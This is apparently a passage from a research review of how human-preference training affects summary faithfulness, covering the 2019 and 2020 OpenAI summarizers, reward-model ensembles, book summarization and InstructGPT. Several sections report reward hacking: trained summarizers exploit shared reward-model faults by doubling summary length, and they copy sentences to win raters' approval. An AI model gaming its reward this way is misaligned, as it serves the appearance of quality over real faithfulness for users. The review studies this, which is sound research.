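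Best-of-N sampling could directly test how much the reward model rewards faithfulness. If half of the supervised model's summaries are faithful, a set of 64 will almost always include many faithful ones. If the summary the reward model scores highest still contains an unsupported statement, the reward model has scored it above all of the faithful ones. Stiennon and colleagues report only raters' overall preferences for the top-scoring summaries, not how many were faithful.

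### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this on TL;DR and other tasks. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each, for a total of 25 reward models per size and task.

At the largest size, the reward models matched raters' choices on TL;DR 71.4 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two of them scored the same 16 summaries, they ranked the same one highest 57 percent of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 40 percent if they did not. Reward models that seem equally good at predicting raters' choices can therefore train a summarizer to write differently.

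Averaging the scores of several reward models improved best-of-64 sampling. The chosen summary beat the supervised model's in 85.3 percent of cases with one reward model, 87.3 percent with five that shared a pretrained model, and 90.0 percent with five that didn't. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have had some of the same faults. A general-purpose language model that had not seen those comparisons detected more cases in which further reinforcement learning made summaries worse.

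Averaging the reward models' scores didn't stop the summarizers from exploiting faults that all the models shared. Even with five separately pretrained reward models, reinforcement learning on TL;DR roughly doubled the length of the summaries and of the longest passage each summary shared with its post. The summaries that raters preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected and copied only slightly more, so training had greatly amplified small preferences.

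Eisenstein and colleagues did not count unsupported statements in these summaries, so the effect on faithfulness is unknown. More copying would suggest fewer unsupported statements, but the longest copied passage grew only about as much as the summary itself, so the rest of the text may also have grown and left more room for them. When they instead used an entailment model to reward XSum summaries for being supported by the source, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

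One explanation for the shared failures is that reinforcement learning can move summaries far from anything in the training data, where all the reward models may err in the same direction. The models can also share errors on familiar summaries. If raters overlook an invented detail, every reward model trained on their choices learns from the same mistaken preference, and averaging the scores can't correct it.

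### Tests of newer reward models

Unlike the 2020 instructions, some newer ones put faithfulness ahead of other qualities. In *OpenGenAlign* (2025), a preference dataset and benchmark for reward models, the judge comparing two XSum summaries must consider hallucination first, coverage second and conciseness third.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) tested current reward models on ContextualJudgeBench, a collection of paired answers that differ in qualities such as faithfulness and completeness. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each of three specialized 8-billion-parameter reward models scored the better summary higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

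| Reward model | More faithful summary | More complete summary | More concise summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 60.0 | 46.0 | 38.8 |
| Selene-1-Mini | 56.8 | 38.3 | 64.1 |
| SFR-Judge | 52.3 | 31.9 | 85.0 |

None of the three models clearly beat guessing on faithfulness. The test set has only about 50 pairs of each kind, which gives a margin of error of around 14 points, so their ranking means little. Skywork-Reward tended to score the less concise summary higher, while SFR-Judge strongly favored concise summaries even at the expense of completeness. A preference for longer text is therefore not inevitable, but favoring shorter text did not make SFR-Judge good at recognizing faithful summaries.

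Franzone and colleagues then trained several general-purpose models on pairs in which the better answer relied on the supplied documents or declined to answer when they were insufficient. The best of these models improved from 56.8 to 72.7 percent across the whole benchmark but stayed at 56.8 percent on faithfulness in summaries. The researchers read 40 of its remaining errors. In 28 percent of them, both answers were long and the model favored the unfaithful one, which was often fluent and closely followed the structure of the source.

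In a much larger test, *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for their central claim. One document in each pair made a claim that language models tend to accept, and the other made a conflicting claim. The researchers scored faithful and unfaithful summaries with the reward model of Tulu 3, an openly released family of language models. It gave the faithful summary the higher score in 97.4 percent of pairs on subjective topics, such as politics and moral questions about history, but in only 78.6 percent on safety topics, such as health misinformation and social bias.

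The reward model favored faithful summaries overall, but less reliably when they repeated a false or offensive claim from the source. A different way of pairing the summaries gave conflicting results, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The unfaithful summaries mostly softened, corrected or reversed a claim in the source. The test is therefore more like the 2020 test with reversed roles than one with invented details, and a reward model could do well on it while failing to penalize an unsupported cause or date.

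## The 2019 models that were accurate by copying

The raters for Ziegler and colleagues in 2019 had a clear rule against information that doesn't appear in the text, and the rule affected the finished model. Preference training raised the share of accurate summaries from 20 percent to 87 percent on Reddit posts and 97 percent on news articles. But the model became more accurate by copying sentences, and a version that kept paraphrasing improved hardly at all in accuracy.

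### Four versions of GPT-2

The experiment used the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, a language model pretrained on web pages. The researchers worked separately on Reddit posts (TL;DR) and CNN/Daily Mail articles, cutting each text to 500 tokens and each summary to 75. They compared four versions of the model on each dataset.

The untrained version had no training in summarization and continued a text that ended with "TL;DR:". The supervised version learned to imitate the reference summaries. The preference-trained version started from the untrained one and learned from 60,000 comparisons in which a rater chose among four summaries, without seeing a reference summary. The combined version started from the supervised one and then went through preference training.

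Some earlier summarizers had a built-in mechanism for copying words from the source. GPT-2 has none, but preference training turned it into what the researchers call a "smart copier". The table shows the percentage of summary sentences that also appear in the source, calculated from figures OpenAI published with the paper.

| Writer of the summary | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.7 | 8.3 |
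| Supervised | 3.1 | 16.4 |
| Preference-trained | 71.0 | 97.5 |
| Combined | 6.0 | 30.4 |
| People (reference) | 1.1 | 3.3 |

Preference training increased copying in both the untrained and the supervised versions. On Reddit posts, it multiplied the untrained version's rate by 19 but only doubled the supervised version's, although both had rarely copied before. The paper doesn't explain this difference.

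The copying was selective. The preference-trained version started its summaries with the source's first three words 28 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 78 percent for news articles. These rates fell to 0.2 percent for posts that opened with a filler word such as "hi" or "okay", and to 1.4 percent for articles that opened with a label and colon, as in "Winner: Simon Wood took home the TV crown". The untrained version also skipped such openings, so the pattern doesn't show that the reward model recognized uninformative text. The reward model may simply have rewarded copying.

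### The accuracy audit

The researchers themselves checked each version's summaries of 30 texts per dataset. They counted a summary as accurate if the source supported every statement in it. The 95 percent intervals below give a plausible range for each true rate.

| Version | Reddit posts | 95% interval | News articles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6 of 30 | 10–37% | 6 of 30 | 10–37% |
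| Supervised | 8 of 30 | 14–44% | 19 of 30 | 46–78% |
| Preference-trained | 26 of 30 | 70–95% | 29 of 30 | 83–99% |
| Combined | 11 of 30 | 22–54% | 20 of 30 | 49–81% |

The paper's text rounds the two best results to 90 and 95 percent.

Thirty texts are enough to show that the copying version was more accurate than the other three, since its intervals don't overlap with theirs, but far too few to show whether preference training helped the supervised version. The increase from 8 to 11 is 10 percentage points, but if the two samples are independent, the true change could be between a fall of 13 points and a rise of 33. The researchers don't mention hiding which version had written which summary. They were "epistemically uneasy" about publishing their own judgments but made an exception for this audit.

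A rough calculation shows how far copying can explain the pattern. It assumes that copied summaries are always accurate, and that preference training changed how often a version copied but not how accurately it paraphrased. On Reddit posts, the untrained version copied 3.7 percent of the time and was accurate 20 percent of the time, so about 17 percent of its paraphrases must have been accurate. At a copying rate of 71 percent, accuracy should rise to 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.17, or 76 percent, about 23 summaries out of 30.

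| Version after preference training | Expected from copying alone | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-trained, Reddit posts | 23 | 26 |
| Preference-trained, news articles | 29 | 29 |
| Combined, Reddit posts | 9 | 11 |
| Combined, news articles | 21 | 20 |

The calculation is approximate because it treats the share of copied sentences as the share of copied summaries, but the results are all close to what copying alone would produce. Preference training made the model accurate by making it copy, and there is little sign that it improved the paraphrases.

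The paraphrases often swapped names or merged sentences that didn't belong together. For example, one article about the boxers Floyd Mayweather and Manny Pacquiao gives Pacquiao's age as 36, but the combined version's summary gives that age to Mayweather.

A model of this size could paraphrase accurately some of the time, since 19 of the supervised version's 30 news summaries were accurate, and reinforcement learning only needs some good outputs to strengthen. If four such summaries of an article were independent, at least one would be accurate 98 percent of the time. The real figure is lower because some articles are harder than others, but early in training raters must usually have had an accurate paraphrase to choose. Either they often chose a different summary, or the reward model, which was the same size as the summarizer, didn't learn to recognize the accurate ones.

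### Copied sentences that mislead

Copying did not always produce a faithful summary. In one of the paper's sample posts, a Reddit user argues that nobody yet knows what went wrong with some voting machines. The user gives a hypothetical example, introduced by "E.g.", of a machine that shows 120 votes instead of 100 because it had to rescan ballots. The preference-trained model copied the example without the "E.g.", so its summary presents made-up numbers as fact. In another post, the writer enjoyed the early seasons of a television series but thought the seventh was terrible, and the summary copies only the praise.

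For *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had annotators examine 1,600 summaries that 16 extractive systems produced from CNN/Daily Mail articles. The annotators found such problems in 30.3 percent of them. Most of the flawed summaries were confusing or one-sided, for example because they used "he" without naming anyone.

Only two of the five types of problem involved claims the source doesn't support. In 3.9 percent of summaries, a word such as "he" or "that" referred to the wrong thing, and in 1.1 percent, passages joined out of context implied a false connection. One article says that climbers leave trash on Mount Everest and "that's why" an Indian army team plans a cleanup. Its summary left out the trash, so the team seemed to be going because most climbers fail to reach the top.

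At most about 5 percent of the extractive summaries were therefore unfaithful in the strict sense, which is consistent with 29 of the 30 news summaries being accurate. Lead-3 had the fewest problems of all 16 systems, because an article's first three sentences usually belong together.

### What the raters preferred

Ziegler and colleagues also had raters compare the preference-trained version with each alternative on 1,024 texts per dataset, with three raters voting on each text. Accuracy alone would have favored the copying version in many of these comparisons. To see how much, suppose raters always choose the accurate summary when only one of the two is accurate, and otherwise choose at random. If the copying version is accurate with probability p and its rival with probability q, raters choose the copying version with probability

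1/2 + (p − q)/2.

The table compares this prediction, based on the audit, with the percentage of texts on which raters preferred the copying version. The audit didn't cover lead-3 or the reference summaries, so the prediction assumes both were always accurate.

| Rival | Reddit, actual | Reddit, predicted | News, actual | News, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96 | 83 | 91 | 88 |
| Supervised | 97 | 80 | 80 | 67 |
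| Combined | 80 | 75 | 74 | 65 |
| Lead-3 | 45 | 43 | 40 | 48 |
| Reference summaries | 96 | 43 | 84 | 48 |

Accuracy can explain much of the preference for the copying version over the other three. It can't explain why raters preferred copied sentences to reference summaries so strongly, unless many of the references were inaccurate. On Reddit posts, even if every reference were inaccurate, the prediction would rise only to 93 percent, which is still too low.

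On both datasets, raters also preferred lead-3, which is just the first three sentences, to the model trained on 60,000 human choices. ROUGE gave a very different ranking. The combined version had the highest average ROUGE score of the four on both datasets, although only 11 of its 30 audited summaries of Reddit posts were accurate.

In the main experiment, raters kept judging new summaries as the model changed. The researchers also tried collecting all 60,000 labels on summaries by the untrained version. They report that the resulting Reddit model often wrote inaccurate summaries, but give no count. Raters preferred the main model to the one trained this way on 65 percent of news articles. For Reddit posts, the paper gives 71 percent in its introduction and 64 percent in its results table.

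One plausible reason is that four out of five summaries by the untrained version were inaccurate and very few were copied, so the reward model was trained on few summaries like those the trained version later produced. Chance may also have contributed, because results varied considerably between training runs. On Reddit posts, for example, the model trained on 60,000 labels lost to one trained on 30,000 in 60 percent of comparisons.

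### Copying as the easiest way to be accurate

One of two explanations that Ziegler and colleagues offer for the copying is that it was the easiest way to obey the instructions, which penalized inaccuracy but not copying. The untrained version sometimes copied. Because those summaries were accurate, raters chose them, and training made copying more frequent.

Other studies confirm that summaries that copy more tend to be more faithful. *FEQA* (2020) found that factual errors are more frequent in summary sentences that differ more from the source's wording. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, measured the effect on Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from the first sentence of a news article. They divided the training examples into four groups by how much of the headline's wording came from the article, and trained a model on each group. People then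 judged the models' headlines for 200 articles.

| Training group | Words taken from the article | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Least copying | 50% | 72% |
| Second | 61% | 80% |
| Third | 74% | 87% |
| Most copying | 87% | 89% |

None of these models was trained specifically for faithfulness, so they show how much faithfulness a model can gain just by copying more. Ladhak and colleagues argue that any new method should beat an ordinary model that copies equally often. Loss truncation, which drops high-loss training examples, failed their test. It raised faithfulness from 83 to 87 percent, but its headlines also copied more, and an ordinary model that copied as much would have been at least as faithful.

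The same experiment shows that headlines can be faithful without heavy copying. When the researchers used human judgments to pick the least copied faithful headline from the four models' outputs, 98 percent of the chosen headlines were faithful, and only 64 percent of their words came from the article. The models had therefore produced faithful paraphrases, but people had to identify them.

Preference training can also deliberately encourage copying. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared six models' answers to 839 questions about supplied texts and found that models that copied more made fewer unsupported statements. They then used only 365 examples to train models to prefer answers that copied heavily. On questions where the supplied text contradicts what a model has learned, one 8-billion-parameter model reached 92.8 percent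 accuracy, compared with 80.2 percent for the best competing method. The preferred answers also had to pass automatic checks for faithfulness, so the training did not reward copying alone.

This explanation fits the audit well, but it doesn't explain why raters strongly preferred the models' summaries to the reference summaries, or why the combined version kept paraphrasing. The supervised version also copied occasionally, so raters should have reinforced its copying in the same way.

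### Copying as a shortcut for raters

The other explanation is that raters used copying as a quick test. A rater has to compare a paraphrase's meaning with the source, but can recognize a copied sentence at a glance. OpenAI describes the rule as "if the summary copies, then select it." The researchers found the reference summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message, so they thought the raters' preference for copied text was a mistake.

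The 2020 project supervised its raters much more closely, which allows a partial test of whether a shortcut explains the preference for copied text. On news articles, its raters also preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries, and the researchers mostly agreed with them. Careful raters can therefore prefer copied news text for other reasons.

On Reddit, however, lead-3 beat the reference summaries on 97 percent of posts in 2019, whereas Stiennon and colleagues report that simple extractive methods did poorly with their raters. This could mean that the 2019 raters had relied on copying. But the 2020 project also used a filtered set of reference summaries. The 2019 data included summaries such as "Emma music gud yes very love magic", so a rater who preferred three copied sentences was not necessarily taking a shortcut.

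Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often their raters chose whichever of two Reddit summaries shared more wording with the post. For summaries by their supervised models, the rate was 56 to 58 percent, slightly above chance. For the smaller of these models, the raters' rate was 58 percent and the researchers' own rate was 62 percent. The difference is within the margin of error, but it suggests that a mild preference for copying can come from careful judgment, since copied text is more often accurate. Nobody has published the same figure for the 2019 raters.

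Both explanations probably contributed. If raters mainly looked for copied text, their choices would give a strong signal when some summaries copied and a weak one when all four paraphrased, which would help explain why the combined version improved so little. A direct test would have raters choose between an accurate paraphrase and misleading copied sentences, like those about the voting machine. Raters who check accuracy rather than look for copying would choose the paraphrase.

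## The 2020 and 2021 models that paraphrased

The best of the 2019 models became accurate by copying sentences. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues trained two main models. Preference training also made the larger one more accurate, but it copied slightly less than it had before that training. It still made errors, and raters gave some of the faulty summaries full marks for accuracy.

### Better than the reference summaries

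On Reddit posts, raters chose the 1.3-billion-parameter preference-trained model's summary over the reference summary 61 percent of the time. The figure was 43 percent for a supervised model ten times as large and about 70 percent for the 6.7-billion-parameter preference-trained model. When raters scored single summaries, the larger preference-trained model got 7 out of 7 for overall quality 45 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the supervised model of the same size and 23 percent for the references.

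Preference training also made the summaries longer, and raters tend to like longer summaries. To estimate the effect of length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted each choice from the sources of the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to 0 gives the expected choice between summaries of equal length. By this estimate, length accounts for about a third of the gap between the larger preference-trained model and its supervised version.

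Poor references may explain some of the rest. The supervised models had learned from whatever summaries Reddit users wrote, and the researchers could not afford to have their own raters write enough good ones for a fairer test. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) ran such a test on short book passages in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, with the same trained raters writing summaries and making comparisons. A 6-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 human summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 human summaries. With twice as much data, the model trained partly on comparisons was clearly better. Raters also made comparisons about three times as fast as they wrote summaries. Preference training therefore improves on imitating even good examples, at least for overall quality.

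### More accurate without more copying

Raters also scored accuracy, coverage and coherence separately. The preference-trained models beat the supervised ones on all three, with the largest gain in coverage. The paper plots the average scores but does not list them. The preference-trained models wrote longer summaries, which gave them more room for errors, so writing less does not explain their gain in accuracy.

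Stiennon and colleagues measured copying using pairs of neighboring words. For each summary, they took the longest series of pairs that appears in the same order in the summary and the source, allowing gaps, and divided its length by the number of pairs in the summary. The table gives the results as percentages. All four models had been trained only on Reddit posts.

| Model | Reddit posts | News articles |
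|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, supervised | 49.0 | 59.5 |
| 1.3B, preference-trained | 53.3 | 64.8 |
| 6.7B, supervised | 48.9 | 56.9 |
| 6.7B, preference-trained | 46.0 | 51.2 |

The larger model's overlap with the source fell on both datasets, so more copying cannot explain why it became more accurate. Copying may explain part of the smaller model's gain, because summaries that copy more tend to be more faithful.

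In 2019, the version of GPT-2 that started from a supervised model also kept paraphrasing, but its accuracy hardly improved. The 2020 project had larger summarizers, larger reward models and better-trained raters. Any of these could account for the difference, and the paper has no experiment that separates their effects.

### News articles without news training

The models trained on Reddit posts also summarized CNN/Daily Mail articles. The pretrained model in the table was given some example summaries in its prompt but was not trained to summarize. T5 is an 11-billion-parameter model developed by other researchers.

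| Summarizer | Average length (characters) | Overall quality (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B, pretrained only | 142 | 4.60 |
| 6.7B, preference-trained on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B, supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, supervised on news | 316 | 5.92 |

The model was slightly worse at summarizing news after learning to imitate Reddit summaries than it was after pretraining alone. After training on human preferences for summaries of the same posts, it did almost as well as a model trained on news, and its summaries were little more than half as long. The preferences it learned from raters were therefore not specific to Reddit.

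Length again explains part of the gain. An extra 100 characters was associated with a score 0.38 points higher for the supervised Reddit model and 0.87 points higher for the preference-trained one. The two models' summaries differed in length by 48 characters, so length accounts for 0.18 to 0.42 points, or between a fifth and a half of the 0.84-point gap.

### Errors in the published samples

The paper prints randomly chosen summaries with their ratings, so readers can check both. In one post, a woman with two jobs forgot to give one boss her schedule from the other job, and the boss left her off that week's schedule. In another, a young man has taken a girl out several times and can't tell whether they are a couple. In the third, a woman complains about her boyfriend's gaming.

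| Post and writer | Statement in the summary | Comparison with the post | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule, 6.7B supervised | She is "scheduled for the wrong week" | Contradicted: she is not on the schedule this week | 5 |
| Schedule, 6.7B preference-trained | All statements | Supported | 7 |
| Dating, reference | Feelings were "obviously mutual" | Unsupported: he is unsure of hers | 4 |
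| Dating, reference (same summary) | They took it slow because of exams | Unsupported: he mentions exams but not as a reason | 4 |
| Dating, 6.7B preference-trained | She is "not interested in" a traditional relationship | Unsupported: he suspects that she doesn't see what they have as one | 7 |
| Dating, 6.7B preference-trained (same summary) | Going out repeatedly may imply that she likes him | Unsupported: he asks whether it implies that they are a couple | 7 |
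| Gaming, 1.3B preference-trained | He plays "all day" | Contradicted: at least two hours a day, and all day on weekends if he can | 7 |
| Gaming, 6.7B preference-trained | All statements | Supported | 7 |

The larger preference-trained model avoided the supervised model's mistake about the schedule. Its two errors about the dating post are subtler. In both, it reused phrases from the post but changed what they refer to, which may be why the rater gave the summary a 7. Under the rubric, any unsupported statement should have limited the score to 5.

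A news example shows the same leniency. An airline removed a family from a flight after their 19-month-old daughter became upset. The pretrained model's summary mentions a son who refused to wear a seatbelt but still got a 6 for accuracy. The smaller preference-trained model got a 4 for a summary in which the removal was "later determined to have been justified". Judging by the other summaries of the article, only the airline had called it justified.

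People also miss small errors when they label single sentences. Zhang and colleagues checked sentences that people had labeled faithful and confirmed that some contained smaller, unsupported claims. If the 2020 raters were equally lenient with every model, the scores overstate the summaries' accuracy but still rank the models correctly. If they were more lenient with confident text, as raters were in a later experiment by Hosking and colleagues, part of the measured improvement in accuracy could be false.

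The paper also prints a randomly chosen comparison between two summaries by the larger preference-trained model. The post is about fleas, and its author has found only one treatment that works, a drug called Comfortis. The first summary contradicts the post by including Comfortis among the products that fleas are becoming resistant to. The second says that nothing has worked and that Comfortis is not a long-term solution. The author does complain at the start that nothing has worked, but then makes an exception for Comfortis. The author also worries about side effects, but the dogs have taken it for about a year without trouble.

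The rater here is choosing between two summaries that each contain an error. The example may make the model look worse than it usually was, because the model must have picked its words with some randomness to write two different summaries of one post. In the main evaluations, it always picked the most probable next word.

Stiennon and colleagues do not report how many summaries contained at least one unsupported statement, and that number can't be worked out from an average accuracy score. They released their ratings, so others can count the scores of 5 or below, but this would miss errors like those in the dating summary. Eisenstein and colleagues later repeated preference training on the same dataset but measured length and copying, not unsupported statements.

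### Summaries of summaries

Wu and colleagues extended the method to whole books, which were too long for their models to read at once or for raters to read before every comparison. A program splits the book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens each. The model summarizes each passage, using its summaries of earlier passages as context. The program then joins these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarizes each group. This continues until one summary covers the whole book, usually after four rounds. The same model does every round. The researchers trained versions with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

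Raters compared summaries much as they had in 2020, with two relevant changes. The instructions were to judge a summary by how well it used its length, and length then had little effect on the ratings. Raters also judged each summary only against the text the model had been given. In the first round this was a passage from the book, but in later rounds it was a set of the model's own summaries. If one of those summaries named the wrong murderer, a later summary that repeated the name would count as accurate.

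The researchers would have preferred to let raters consult the book when the summaries were confusing or contradictory. They decided against it because the available models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time and book access would have complicated the software and the raters' task.

The final test used 40 popular books published in 2020, after GPT-3's training data was collected. Two raters read each book, wrote their own summaries, and scored the models' summaries and each other's. Preference training clearly improved the 175-billion-parameter model. Its best version scored 6 out of 7 on just over 5 percent of its summaries and 5 on just over 15 percent, but its average was far below the human average.

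The paper prints summaries of five of these books with their accuracy scores. The researchers chose the books at random from those for which the preference-trained model had one summary with the overall score they wanted to illustrate.

| Book | Preference-trained, overall | Preference-trained, accuracy | Supervised, accuracy | Human, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *In an Instant* | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
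| *Transcendent Kingdom* | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| *The Vanishing Half* | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| *Big Summer* | 5.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| *Dear Edward* | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 7.0 |

Because of this selection, the column averages mean little. But the table shows that a summary in roughly the top fifth, such as the one of *Big Summer*, could still have substantial errors.

The most frequent and serious problem that raters reported was confusion between characters. In *In an Instant*, a girl called Finn dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost, while her friend Mo survives and investigates. The preference-trained model's summary has Mo die in the crash and makes Finn's brother the brother of her sister's boyfriend.

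Other errors came from what the model had learned in pretraining. Its summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* mentioned characters who appear only in the original trilogy. The researchers also gave it a Harry Potter book with many characters renamed, including Voldemort, and it still expanded "you-know-who" to "Voldemort".

### How errors travel upward

A model can misinterpret a passage when it doesn't have the rest of the book. In one scene of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The model was given only a short passage and summarized this as a marriage proposal, although the chapter makes clear that it is an invitation to dance. In the next round, the model is given only the summary, which contains no sign of the error.

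Books also contain lies and mistaken beliefs. The paper includes a summary of the first Harry Potter book in which Harry's parents "were killed in a car crash". His aunt and uncle tell him this, but he later learns that Voldemort murdered his parents. The summary also has Harry "realize" that Snape is after the Sorcerer's Stone, although the thief turns out to be Quirrell. Both statements fit what Harry believes at that point in the story. They probably entered the summary in an early round without being marked as beliefs.

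Splitting a book can also turn one character into two. In *Transcendent Kingdom*, the narrator's brother, Nana, becomes addicted to painkillers after a basketball injury and dies of an overdose. In the model's summary, a brother named Buzz dies of an overdose, and then Nana does too. If he had different names in different passages, a model that saw only summaries of those passages could easily have missed that the names belonged to the same person.

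Small errors add up quickly. As a rough calculation, suppose the model gets 5 percent of statements wrong in each round and never corrects an earlier mistake. After four rounds, about 81 percent (0.95⁴) of the statements are still faithful to the book, but a rater who compares the final summary with its direct input would find 95 percent of them accurate. The real scores fell in a similar way, with summaries of whole books rated much lower than summaries in any single round.

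More training on the later rounds did not solve the problem. A model trained only on the first part of each book, with a single round of combining summaries, did about as well on whole books as one trained on every round. Wu and colleagues suspect that poor input was one reason, because raters agreed less often when they worked from incoherent summaries. They also had raters highlight inaccurate passages and trained a model on these highlights before turning it into a reward model. This did not help, but they describe the attempt as very exploratory.

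### Checking a summary against a whole book

The raters in the final test needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book. Even someone who has read it may struggle to check a statement, because the evidence may be spread over several chapters or only implied. Confirming that something never happens can require searching the whole book. Researchers have often avoided this work. *LongEval* (2023), which offers guidelines for human evaluation, surveyed 162 papers on summarizing long texts and found that 73 percent included no human evaluation of the models' summaries.

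Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, saved reading time by hiring 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure. Five models summarized 26 books, mostly by the same method of combining summaries. GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims, and the readers checked each one, with the text at hand. It took a reader about 11 hours to check five summaries of one book. The results are in percent of claims:

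| Model | Tokens read at once | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Could not verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7 | 17.2 | 11.5 | 2.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6 | 12.1 | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2 | 16.0 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 0.4 |

Even the summaries by Claude 3 Opus, the best model, were rarely free of errors. Each had about 23 claims, of which about two on average were not fully supported. If such claims occurred independently of one another, only 11 percent of its summaries would have none.

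Claude 3 Opus could read most of the books whole, which avoids errors from combining summaries. But this can't fully explain its lead, because GPT-4 Turbo read up to 100,000 tokens at once and did no better than GPT-4 with 2,048. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, since the five models differ in many other ways.

These errors are hard to find. Judging by the readers' explanations, half of the 205 unfaithful claims the researchers analyzed could be refuted only by indirect reasoning. For example, one summary of a novel has a mother confront the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript, and the reader objected that no such confrontation takes place. Automatic checks did poorly. The best one, which gave Claude 3 Opus the entire book and a single claim, had an F1 score of 58.2 out of 100 for detecting unfaithful claims. Giving the model only the quotations that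 readers had cited worked less well.

Later counts of unfaithful claims in book summaries vary widely. *VeriTrail* (2025), which traces claims back through the rounds of summarizing, used new summaries of 22 books from the earlier study. It found that 12 percent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's claims and 14 percent of GPT-4's were not fully supported, compared with 28 and 22 percent in the earlier study. The new dataset left out redundant claims, and differences in labeling may also have contributed, so the lower figures don't necessarily mean that the summaries had improved.

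Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, report much higher error rates. They gave six models the full text of 16 novels, most of them published in 2025, and asked for summaries that answered questions about particular parts. Depending on the model and the type of question, 45 to 64 percent of the sentences were faithful. GPT-4o judged the sentences and agreed with experts 91.6 percent of the time, compared with 67.8 percent for crowdworkers.

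The judge was this accurate only because it saw a single 4,000-token section of the novel. An earlier method that gave GPT-4o the full text scored 52.9 percent, barely better than guessing. But with only one section to check, the judge could count a sentence as unfaithful when its support was in another chapter, so the true error rates may be lower. GPT-4o also ranked as the most faithful summarizer, and judges tend to favor their own output. The six models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

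Using recent novels makes it less likely that a model already knows the plot. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries of 25 well-known books that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the full text with summaries they wrote from memory. A language model judge usually preferred the summaries based on the text, but for a few books, including *Hamlet* and *Ulysses*, it often preferred the ones from memory. An accurate summary of a famous book is therefore weak evidence that a model can summarize an unfamiliar one faithfully.

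People can check a summary's faithfulness more easily when they judge less at once or have another summary to compare it with. In the *LongEval* experiments, asking raters to judge smaller units, such as clauses, reduced the standard deviation between their faithfulness scores from 18.5 to 6.8. For *LongNovel*, two annotators saw each faulty summary beside a faithful one, along with the source, and their agreement on which summaries contained errors reached 0.902. However, many of those errors were planted, and raters in ordinary preference training may have no faithful summary to compare with.

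## Unsupported content in general-purpose assistants

A dedicated summarizer always has a source to follow. A general-purpose assistant also writes stories, suggests names and answers questions from memory, and in some of these tasks the user wants it to make things up. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on all such tasks with a single reward model. About 57 percent of the requests in the reward model's training data called for new text or brainstorming, and only 4.2 percent called for summaries. Closed-domain requests, which include summaries and questions about a supplied passage, made up 19.4 percent. The reward model therefore had to score invented details as errors or as acceptable depending on the request.

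InstructGPT's reward model also had only 6 billion parameters, even when it scored the outputs of a model with 175 billion. The researchers chose this size because it saved computing power and because larger reward models were less stable to train. In the 2020 project, the larger of two reward models was much better at penalizing a stock question that the post didn't support, so a larger one might have helped InstructGPT too.

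### InstructGPT compared with GPT-3

Raters in the final evaluation, who put truthfulness first, found made-up information in 21 percent of InstructGPT's outputs on closed-domain requests and 41 percent of GPT-3's.

Part of the improvement came from learning to do the task at all. In one published example, GPT-3 was given a news item about unemployment and asked for one positive and one negative trend, as two bullet points. It ignored the request and continued the article, adding statistics on long-term unemployment and a quotation from an economist, none of which were in the passage. A model that treats every prompt as text to continue will invent a great deal, even if it understands the source well.

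The first of InstructGPT's two bullet points says that recent job gains were greater than in earlier months, but the passage says that the pace of gains had slowed. The second says that uncertainty may stop employers from retaining staff, but the passage mentions only hiring. The researchers picked this request from a set of 15 to show a range of tasks, but they didn't select the outputs.

Part of the drop from 41 to 21 percent therefore comes from the model attempting the task more often, and part may come from it inventing less while doing so. A fairer comparison would use GPT-3 with a prompt that shows it how to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues compared overall preference for such a version. Raters chose the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT over plain GPT-3 85 percent of the time, but over the prompted version only 71 percent of the time. The paper's text doesn't give the prompted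 version's rate of invented content.

### The model trained only to imitate

The researchers also trained a supervised model on answers written by contractors, without reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, reports made-up content in 41.4 percent of outputs from GPT-3, 7.8 percent from the supervised model and 17.2 percent from InstructGPT. The paper gives a rate of 21 percent for InstructGPT, and neither the paper nor the announcement explains the difference.

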